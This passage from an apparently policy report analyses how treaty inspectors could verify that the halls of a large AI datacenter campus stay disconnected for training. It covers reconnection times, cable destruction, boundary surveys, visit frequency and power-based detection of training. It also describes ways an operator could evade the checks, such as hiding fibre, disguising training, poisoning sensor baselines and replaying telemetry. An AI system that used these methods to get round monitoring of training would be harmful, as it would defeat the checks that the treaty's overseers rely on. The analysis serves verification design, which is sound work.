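The amount of networking is comparable. Patel and Nishball count 98,304 transceivers on the GPU side alone in a typical cluster of this size. Two months is therefore a fair upper limit for cabling a hall of 100,000 accelerators from scratch, as long as the parts arrive on time. Reconnecting existing halls should be faster, though perhaps not if their owners had to bury new ducts for hundreds of trunk cables.

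### Testing and restarting

New links often fail at first because of dust on a connector, a bent fibre or a cable in the wrong port. If 1 percent of the 114,000 links had a fault and each repair took 30 minutes, 50 technicians would need about 11 hours. Finding the faults could take longer than repairing them, especially if several cables were plugged into each other's ports.

A large cluster has frequent link failures even when each link is reliable. Patel and Nishball calculate that a new cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have its first failure after about 26 minutes if each link lasted five years on average. In the clusters they describe, one failed link can stop a whole server. OpenAI and Microsoft use a newer design that routes around broken links, so an owner with that design could start training while technicians were still repairing faults.

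The halls then need software that treats them as one machine, including a scheduler that assigns jobs to computers in every hall. After months of separate operation, the halls may have overlapping network addresses, different software versions and separate administrator accounts. Setting up the shared software might take a few hours if the owners saved the old settings and rehearsed the change. If they had changed their halls independently, one or two weeks would be more realistic.

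Low-communication training avoids much of this work. Each hall can keep its own scheduler and start its own learner, and the learners need only a common model and an address for exchanging updates. The owners could test the software in advance with a small model whose updates fit within the gateway limit. Separate owners would first have to agree on the run and trust each other with the model, which could take longer than any technical step.

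Loading the model takes very little time. A single 800 Gbit/s link can carry the 12 TB training state between halls in two minutes. Inside a hall, accelerators can copy the model directly from each other's memory. Patel and Nishball estimate that filling an H100's 80 GB of memory at 400 Gbit/s takes 1.6 seconds.

A hall that was already training would lose little work by switching to a joint run. Developers who save the model only once every 100 steps lose at most 99 steps in an interruption, or less than 17 minutes if each step takes 10 seconds. They could save a copy just before the switch and lose nothing.

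With parts on site, restoring the full fabric would take about eight days, with three days of manual work, three of testing and two of software changes. For a prepared owner who needs only 240 links, one or two days is a cautious estimate if the trunk cables are gone, and a few hours could be enough if they are still there.

### Reversibility as both sides see it

Scher and Thiergart count easy reversal as both a benefit and a weakness of limits on network bandwidth. They discuss small pods with a physical switch that changes the speed of their network equipment between about 1 Mbit/s and 400 Gbit/s, so restoring a pod's connection could take seconds. If researchers found a way to conduct large training runs safely, operators could remove the limits without replacing any chips. States might also agree to the limits more readily because the equipment gives them "an easy out" if they decide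 to leave the treaty.

But another government can leave just as easily. Scher and Thiergart cite the US withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran as an example of a change in domestic priorities ending a commitment. They conclude that limits meant to last for decades need something more permanent than network equipment. Other methods would have similar trouble over that time, because a determined state could eventually build its own unregulated chips.

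Each party would like to reconnect its own campus quickly and have its rivals take as long as possible. Suppose one state kept its parts in storage and could restore the full fabric in 6 days, while another had destroyed its parts and needed 146. The first would have a lead of 140 days, enough for six runs of 10^27 FLOP on a campus of the reference size. Two states would therefore probably want the same cuts and storage rules to apply to both, even if they disagreed about how severe the cuts should be.

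Slow restoration also has a disadvantage for a party that keeps the agreement. If it discovered that a rival had a secret cluster, it might want to reconnect its own campus as quickly as possible, and it would fall further behind if that took five months. But if restoration took only a few hours, each side would have to worry in every crisis that the other was about to start reconnecting first. A government that trusts the inspectors would worry less about secret clusters and have more reason to accept slow restoration.

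The usefulness of a delay depends on the training run it is meant to prevent. A run of 10^27 FLOP takes 91 days in one hall and 23 days on the undivided campus, so reconnecting the halls saves at most 68 days. If restoring the links took longer than that, the owner would finish sooner by training in one hall.

A run ten times as large would take one hall about 910 days and the whole campus about 228, so reconnecting the halls would be worthwhile even if it caused a year's delay. In general, reconnecting is worthwhile unless the delay exceeds three quarters of the time one hall would need for the run. Replacing 240 links is quick enough to be worthwhile for any run lasting more than a few days.

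The main benefit of reversibility for a private owner is the chance to recover the value of a gigawatt campus if the law changes. The halls can earn money from inference in the meantime, so waiting several months for parts would cost much less than closing them.

### Destroying the core switches and trunk cables

Destroying the old equipment instead of storing it would increase the time needed to restore the full fabric from about a week to months, if the owner had to wait for replacements like any other customer. Destroying it would also protect against an owner who expelled the inspectors and seized everything in the monitored store.

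The equipment is cheap compared with the machines it connects. At an assumed $50,000 per switch and $1,000 per transceiver, replacing 1,800 switches and 228,000 transceivers would cost about $320 million. That is about 0.6 percent of the cost of the reference campus's accelerators, which would be about $51 billion at the prices reported for Abilene. Selling the parts to an unrelated buyer would delay the owner nearly as much.

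Destroying the trunk cables matters more than destroying the core switches, because the owner could bypass the switches. To replace the cables, the owner would have to buy new ribbon cable, then spend one to six weeks after delivery pulling it through the ducts and splicing it at both ends. Crews should remove and destroy the full length of each cable, since the owner could use any section left behind as part of a new route.

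The optical fibre in all the trunk cables would cost between $0.7 million and $5.7 million at about $6.30 per fibre-kilometre, the general price Tom's Hardware gives. Finished cable costs more, and TrendForce expects the price of fibre used inside data centers to average over five times its 2025 level. The trunk cables probably still offer the longest delay for the least money.

That delay applies only to restoring the full fabric. Even if crews destroyed every core switch, transceiver and trunk cable, the owner could take 480 transceivers from the halls' spares and buy four 144-fibre cables. If the cables could run across open ground, the halls could train together again within a day or two, at about 90 percent of their former speed.

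## Inspecting a partition

A single undeclared cable can be enough to train a model across two halls, and each hall of the reference campus has about 256,000 legitimate links. Inspectors therefore have to find a few cables among hundreds of thousands, in buildings the owners know far better.

### Checking walls instead of ports

The obvious method is to trace a random sample of links. If inspectors check 10 percent of 100,000 links, they have a 90 percent chance of missing a single undeclared link and a 66 percent chance of missing all four links in an undeclared ring. Ordinary data-parallel training needs 240 links, and the chance of missing them all is about one in 100 billion. Sampling therefore works against ordinary data-parallel training but hardly at all against DiLoCo, which needs far fewer links.

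A larger sample helps little. To have a 95 percent chance of finding a single hidden link, inspectors must check 95 percent of the ports. At one minute per port, that takes almost 1,600 hours, and the owner could add a cable the next day. The sample also comes from the owner's list of ports, and someone hiding a link is unlikely to use a port on that list.

Inspecting the openings in a hall's walls, floor and roof is easier than inspecting its internal network. Any cable between two halls has to leave one and enter the other, whichever ports it uses inside, so inspectors can ignore the network and examine every opening. If a hall had 200 openings and each took one inspector half an hour, ten inspectors could check them all in ten hours.

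This method also has weak points. A coated optical fibre is only a quarter of a millimetre thick, so someone could hide one inside a power cable or cooling pipe. Someone could also add new routes between the halls. The rules could require a strip of bare ground around each hall, so that cameras would show anyone digging or laying a cable. Two halls in one building have no such strip between them, so inspectors would need access to both sides of the dividing wall. Radio links and drives carried through the door need separate checks.

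### The baseline survey

The owner first gives the inspectors drawings of every opening and duct, with the purpose, fibre count and end points of each cable. Inspectors should also collect documents that the owner did not prepare for them, such as contractors' invoices, telecoms companies' route maps and the original construction drawings. If an old drawing shows a duct that is missing from the owner's new drawings, inspectors can check that location first.

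The best time for the survey is after the crews have cut the links and before the owner switches the accelerators back on. Almost nothing should be sending data then, so any light in a fibre or any radio signal needs an explanation. Inspectors can also open cabinets without interrupting customers. The owner loses about $6 million a day in revenue while a hall is idle, and so will want the inspectors to finish quickly. Checking the boundary should take a day or two, but checking every port could take weeks.

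Four methods are useful, and each has gaps:

| Method | How it works | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical reflectometry | An instrument sends a light pulse into a fibre and times the reflections | The fibre's length, joints, sharp bends and end point | Fibres that inspectors cannot connect to, and the content of the data |
| Live-fibre detector | A clamp bends a fibre slightly and measures the light that leaks out | Whether the fibre carries a signal, and usually in which direction | Links whose lasers are off during the visit, and fibres inside a closed trunk cable |
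| Duct count | Inspectors count the cables at both ends of a duct | Added or missing cables | A replacement cable of the same thickness with more fibres, and ducts missing from the drawings |
| Laser scan | A scanner measures the distance to millions of points and builds a 3D model of the room | New holes, cable trays and cabinets | Anything behind a panel or inside a bundle, and whether a cable carries power or data |

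Light travels about 200 metres per microsecond in glass, so a reflectometer can measure the length of a short fibre to within about a metre. If a drawing shows a fire-alarm fibre ending at a junction box 180 metres away, but the last reflection comes from 640 metres, the fibre evidently goes somewhere else.

Testing one fibre takes about a minute, which is too slow for the 57,000 to 455,000 fibres in a hall's old trunk cables. Once crews remove those cables, perhaps a few hundred fibres still cross the wall, and inspectors can test them all. They can also shine a light into an unused fibre in one hall and check whether the light appears in the next.

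Laser scans are most useful on later visits, when software can compare each new scan with the first. The comparison shows only changes, so a hidden cable that was already there during the first scan will look normal in every later one. Inspectors therefore have to compare each opening with the drawings by hand during the baseline survey.

### Watching the halls after they restart

Between visits, seals and cameras cover the boundary. The cameras should point at the sealed ducts, the cable rooms and the ground between halls, but they don't need to show the racks.

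Inspectors read their own meter at each gateway and compare the traffic with the limits and with the hall's declared work. If the owner declares that a hall served customers at full power for a month, but the hall sent out almost no text, its accelerators were doing something else. They may have been training a model within the hall, which is legal, but the owner should have declared it.

On a routine visit, inspectors read the seals, repeat the duct counts and scans, and check the stock of spare transceivers. On a surprise visit, they choose the rooms after they arrive. Any wait at the gate is a problem, because a technician can unplug a patch cable in minutes. Electronic seals and cameras that keep recording during the wait reduce the risk.

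Interviews need no new technology. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes them as relatively simple and well established, but says their effectiveness depends on how well accomplices can lie. The most useful interviews are with technicians and outside contractors, questioned separately about particular events. An inspector might ask who worked in the cable room on a given night and what they brought with them, then compare the answers with door records, overtime payments and the contractor's invoices.

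Inspectors also check leases, cloud contracts and reseller agreements for any single party that decides what runs in two halls. Purchase records can give early warning of an attempt to connect halls, because an owner may order fibre cable or hire a splicing crew before anyone tampers with a seal.

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) describes a precedent for checking goods at the gate. Thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left to make sure that none carried a banned missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

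Transceivers are much harder to find than missiles. The 480 transceivers needed for 240 links would fit in a rucksack. Several hundred metres of multi-fibre cable would need a drum, so the cable is easier to catch at the gate than the transceivers. Model weights are also easy to hide, since a memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a 2-trillion-parameter model at 4 bits per value.

Checks at the door are more likely to catch frequent deliveries than a single one. Low-communication training by courier would need about 17 deliveries a day to each hall. Even if a bag check found a hidden memory card only one time in ten, guards at each hall would have an 83 percent chance of finding at least one card on any given day. They would probably miss a single transfer of synthetic data or a finished model.

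### How often inspectors have to come

If visits are random, with an average interval I, the chance that none falls within a breach of length D is e^(−D/I). The chance of detection is therefore:

> detection probability = 1 − e^(−D/I)

A breach lasting 60 days has an 86 percent chance of detection if visits are 30 days apart on average. Shorter breaches are much harder to catch:

| Length of the breach | Visits every 30 days | Every 7 days | Every day |
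|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 1% | 4% | 22% |
| 2 days | 6% | 25% | 86% |
| 7 days | 21% | 63% | 99.9% |
| 23 days, one run of 10^27 FLOP on the whole campus | 54% | 96% | almost 100% |
| 60 days | 86% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

These figures hold only if inspectors always find the breach when they visit while it lasts. If they overlook it half the time, the 86 percent falls to 63 percent. A fixed schedule would be worse, because an owner who knew that the next visit was 30 days away could connect the halls for four weeks with no risk that a visit would reveal it.

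A prepared owner could reconnect the halls in a day or two. Inspectors would have to visit every 21 hours on average to have a 90 percent chance of catching a two-day breach before it ended.

A broken seal is still evidence after the owner has removed the cable. But if inspectors visit at random times, 30 days apart on average, the next visit will come an average of 30 days after the seal is broken, which is long enough for even a 23-day run to finish. The authority can expect to stop a run only if a seal or camera sends an alert as soon as the partition is opened.

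Remote monitoring is already common. In the 33 arms control treaties that Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined, inspectors from international institutions used it eight to nine times as often as inspectors whom states sent to each other. The researchers propose continuous monitoring as the main method for an AI treaty, with visits as a backstop. They report that the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. If these were spread evenly, each facility would have one about every five months, which would catch a 60-day breach in progress only about a third of the time.

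Keeping inspectors on site, as at Votkinsk, makes more sense for a gigawatt campus. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say an international inspector earns $80,000 to $130,000 a year, so thirty would cost at most $3.9 million a year, less than one hall earns in a day. They also worry that AI companies would hire the inspectors away, since senior machine-learning engineers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. This should be less of a problem for a partition, because most of the work requires people who understand cables, locks and building plans.

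### The centrifuge cascades at Fordow

Nuclear inspectors have already had to verify that an operator kept parts of a plant disconnected. At Fordow, an underground enrichment plant in Iran, centrifuges are joined by pipes into groups called cascades, in which each stage enriches uranium a little further. Connecting two cascades makes producing highly enriched uranium more efficient.

Under an interim agreement with six world powers, Iran stopped running cascades at Fordow in interconnected pairs in January 2014. It reconnected them in pairs seven years later, in January 2021, to enrich uranium to 20 percent.

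The undeclared change came later and involved newer machines. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023), Iran declared in November 2022 that two cascades of 166 IR-6 centrifuges each could now operate as an interconnected pair. On 22 November inspectors confirmed that Iran was enriching uranium up to 60 percent in this arrangement.

Inspectors made an unannounced visit on 16 January 2023. Iran said it changed how the pipes connected the cascades later that day, after the inspectors had finished. At their next unannounced visit, on 21 January, inspectors found that the connections differed substantially from those Iran had declared. The IAEA wrote to Iran on 23 January that it should have declared the change in advance, and Iran supplied an updated declaration two days later.

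The second visit came five days after the first. If visits had been random and a month apart on average, the chance of one within five days would have been 15 percent. The inspectors noticed the change because they compared the pipework with the declared design. If they had checked only enrichment levels, they could have missed it, because the plant was still using the same material to make the same product.

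Iran denied breaking the rules. World Nuclear News' *Four nations call on Iran to comply with its obligations* quotes a foreign ministry spokesman saying that the November declaration had already specified all the modes of enrichment. A hall's operator could make a similar argument if its drawings described a duct only as "for communications". The hall's declaration should therefore name each cable and its end points, and the rules should require approval before any change.

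One of the cascades also had modified pipework that made it easier to reconfigure. A partitioned campus poses a similar risk if the owner keeps optical circuit switches or prepared patch panels, so inspectors should record any equipment that would speed up reconnection, even if nobody is using it.

A hall is harder to inspect than Fordow. Inspectors at Fordow had to examine two cascades and large fixed pipes, while a hall has hundreds of thousands of thin cables that staff move during normal repairs. Enrichment also leaves particles that inspectors can collect with a cloth and analyse later, but a training run leaves no such residue once someone unplugs the cable and erases the records. Even at Fordow, finding the change did not give the IAEA the power to reverse it.

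### Power use as indirect evidence

*EasyRider* (2026) reports that an NVIDIA H100's power draw can fall by 80 percent almost instantly when the accelerators in a data-parallel job pause to exchange gradients. The accelerators pause together, so the whole hall's power use rises and falls with each step, and inspectors can measure this variation on the supply cable without touching the machines.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested software that follows this rhythm as it slowly speeds up or slows down. When the operator did not try to hide training runs, the software detected at least 96 percent of them from five minutes of data, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate. The meter needed to take only two readings a second, each averaged over half a second or less.

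The most effective disguise was varying the amount of work in each step. This hid 13 percent of runs for a full day, but in a small training experiment it required 93 percent more computation to reach the same result.

Kimpson and colleagues based their detection results on simulated power data because they had no measurements from a real facility. Their software searches for rhythms of 0.3 to 1.7 cycles per second, but a normal step in Meta's large training runs takes about 20 seconds, which gives a rhythm of 0.05 cycles per second. They note that a verifier could search for slower rhythms by analysing longer stretches of data.

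Each hall may legally train a model by itself, so detecting training doesn't prove a breach. Inspectors need to know whether two halls are training the same model.

#### Comparing the halls' rhythms

If two halls run one data-parallel job, their steps stay synchronized throughout, whereas the steps of independent jobs drift apart. With step times of 10 and 10.1 seconds, for example, one hall would gain a full step on the other about every 17 minutes. A few hours of power data from both halls should be enough to tell whether they are running one job or two. Each hall needs a meter on its own supply, because a meter at a shared grid connection records only the total, as *Spatial Load Correlation in AI Data-Center-Dominated Power Systems* (2026) points out.

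The closest published test is by Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*. They simulated three data centers drawing 200 to 250 MW each, about the size of a hall, with one power reading per second. Their index measures how much of the variation in power is common to all the sites. For N sites with equal variation and the same correlation ρ between every pair, it is:

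> synchronization index = (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

With three sites, the index is 0.33 if their power use is unrelated and 1 if it rises and falls exactly together. In the simulation, it was already about 0.52 in normal operation because the sites' cooling systems switched on and off on the same cycle.

The method detected 52 percent of the time windows in which the sites moved together and raised false alarms in 20.8 percent of normal ones. At one window per second, that would mean about 750 false alarms an hour. Chaudhary and colleagues used correlations in the same data to decide which windows counted as synchronized, so the test doesn't show how well the index would identify an actual joint job. They wanted to warn grid operators within seconds. Inspectors could wait for hours, which should reduce errors, but nobody appears to have tested that.

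Separate jobs might also synchronize without any data link. *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?* (Le Roux Tardif, 2026), a theoretical study that uses no facility data, examines jobs that share a power limit. When total demand is high, the control system slows all the jobs, so each one affects the others' timing. In the model, a fast control system pushes the jobs' power peaks apart, but one that reacts with a delay of more than half a step can pull them together. Giving each hall its own power limit would avoid the problem.

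#### What low-communication training would show

Low-communication training probably removes most of this evidence, because each hall would run on its own timing for hundreds of steps, much as it would when training alone. No published study appears to have measured the power use of such a run across several sites.

A careless operator could still leave a slower pattern. If several halls stopped computing during each exchange and followed the Covenant run's timing, they would all pause together for over a minute, 68 times a day, and even a slow meter would show the pauses.

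But Streaming DiLoCo keeps the accelerators computing during an exchange, and Decoupled DiLoCo doesn't require the halls to keep pace with each other. Inspectors could still check whether the halls start, stop and save copies at the same times. *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) assumes that the parts of a divided job start and save their work together, but a cautious operator could stagger these events too. Power meters are therefore least useful for detecting the kind of joint training that needs the fewest cables.

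#### Why a flat line proves nothing

Operators also have legitimate reasons to smooth their power use. According to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026), the American utility Southern Company limits power swings that repeat 0.1 to 5 times per second to 10 MW at a facility's grid connection. That is 4 percent of a 250 MW hall's power.

*EasyRider* proposes power supplies that turn sudden changes in a rack's power use into gradual ones lasting tens of seconds. At Meta, Ardestani and colleagues used software that makes GPUs do extra calculations during the pauses, and the training pulses disappeared completely from a large cluster's power use.

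If batteries or other storage do the smoothing, Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing the meter between the storage and the accelerators. Inspectors could also measure the storage itself, which has to charge and discharge in the same rhythm as the accelerators' power use. Neither method helps if the accelerators run extra calculations to keep their power use constant.

#### Sensors on individual accelerators

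Measurements at the accelerator are much more detailed. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one NVIDIA H200 GPU. From five-second recordings, their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on previously unseen models. They also tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28 to 69 percent.

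The hardest method to detect was fine-tuning a small set of added parameters in short bursts between inference tasks. The software caught 48 to 88 percent of these cases without earlier examples of the method, and at least 98 percent with an extra rule that checked for the brief power dip when the parameters change.

Such probes would be useful if the authority licensed some halls for inference only. Random sampling works here, unlike with cables, because a large training job occupies many accelerators. If 10 percent of a hall's accelerators were training, 50 randomly placed probes would miss all of them only 0.5 percent of the time. Inspectors would have to move the probes without warning, or the operator could keep the job away from them. The probes would not help much against reinforcement learning across several halls, because a hall that generates rollouts is doing inference.

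The recordings used to set up a sensor need as much protection as the first laser scan. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, trained a monitor only on permitted work and had it flag anything different. On one H200, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden between inference tasks, with a median delay of three seconds.

Kimpson then added 18 five-second windows of training (90 seconds) to the baseline recordings that set the alarm threshold. The monitor no longer detected any of the training in a run that shared the GPU with inference. It still recognised ordinary training, so a simple test would not have revealed the fault. Inspectors should therefore control what runs on the machine during the baseline recordings.

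### Why software meters need independent hardware

Accelerators already measure their own power, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) identified training with 98.2 percent accuracy across nine GPU models, using nine such readings taken once a second (*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). Accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent on the hardest disguised workloads.

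This works for a cloud company checking its customers, who don't control the underlying machines. But the operator of a hall controls all the software, including the program that reports the readings. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that the operator could invent readings or replay old ones from a permitted job, and that a better classifier would not help. Rahman and Tajdari therefore assume that hardware would prevent an operator from changing the readings or inserting false ones.

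MIRI's July 2026 traffic monitor had the same weakness. An inspector-owned meter in a sealed box on the gateway or supply cable doesn't depend on the operator's software.

Inspectors can still use the operator's readings if they compare them with a physical meter. Suppose the operator of a 250 MW hall reports 5,000 accelerators as idle while each draws 1 kW more than reported. The hall's supply meter would then show 5 MW more than the operator's readings, a 2 percent difference that a good meter can detect. The comparison would fail if the operator replayed readings from a permitted job that used the same amount of power.

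### What inspectors need not see

Baker and colleagues warn that verification without proper limits could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power. Checking a partition exposes less sensitive information than checking most AI rules, because inspectors mainly need to know whether anything crosses the boundary. They don't need to see model weights, training data, customers' requests, source code or a map of the hall's internal network.

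Inspectors need to enter rooms that contain confidential equipment. Arms control treaties handle this with managed access, which lets a site restrict what inspectors see as long as it offers them another way to answer their question. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, a site may cover sensitive equipment, log off its computers and let inspectors choose a random selection of rooms to enter.

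In an AI hall, staff could cover the racks and switch off the screens before escorting the inspectors along the walls. If a cabinet hid a possible opening, the owner could cover the cabinet's front but would have to let the inspectors see the wall behind it. The owner could check photographs and laser scans before the inspectors took them off the site. Both sides would keep a sealed copy of the originals so the inspectors could challenge any deletion.

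Power data can be sensitive. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work in which researchers used physical signals such as power use to recover the structure and weights of neural networks. Fast recordings from individual accelerators should therefore stay inside a sealed on-site device that reports only whether it detected a departure from the declared work. A meter that reads the whole hall's power twice a second reveals much less, though its data could still show a competitor when a large training run began.

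Contracts also contain secrets, such as prices and delivery dates. An auditor could read them under a duty of confidentiality and tell the authority only whether one party controls two halls. The same auditor would have to read the contracts for all four halls to detect a tenant that had rented two through different resellers.
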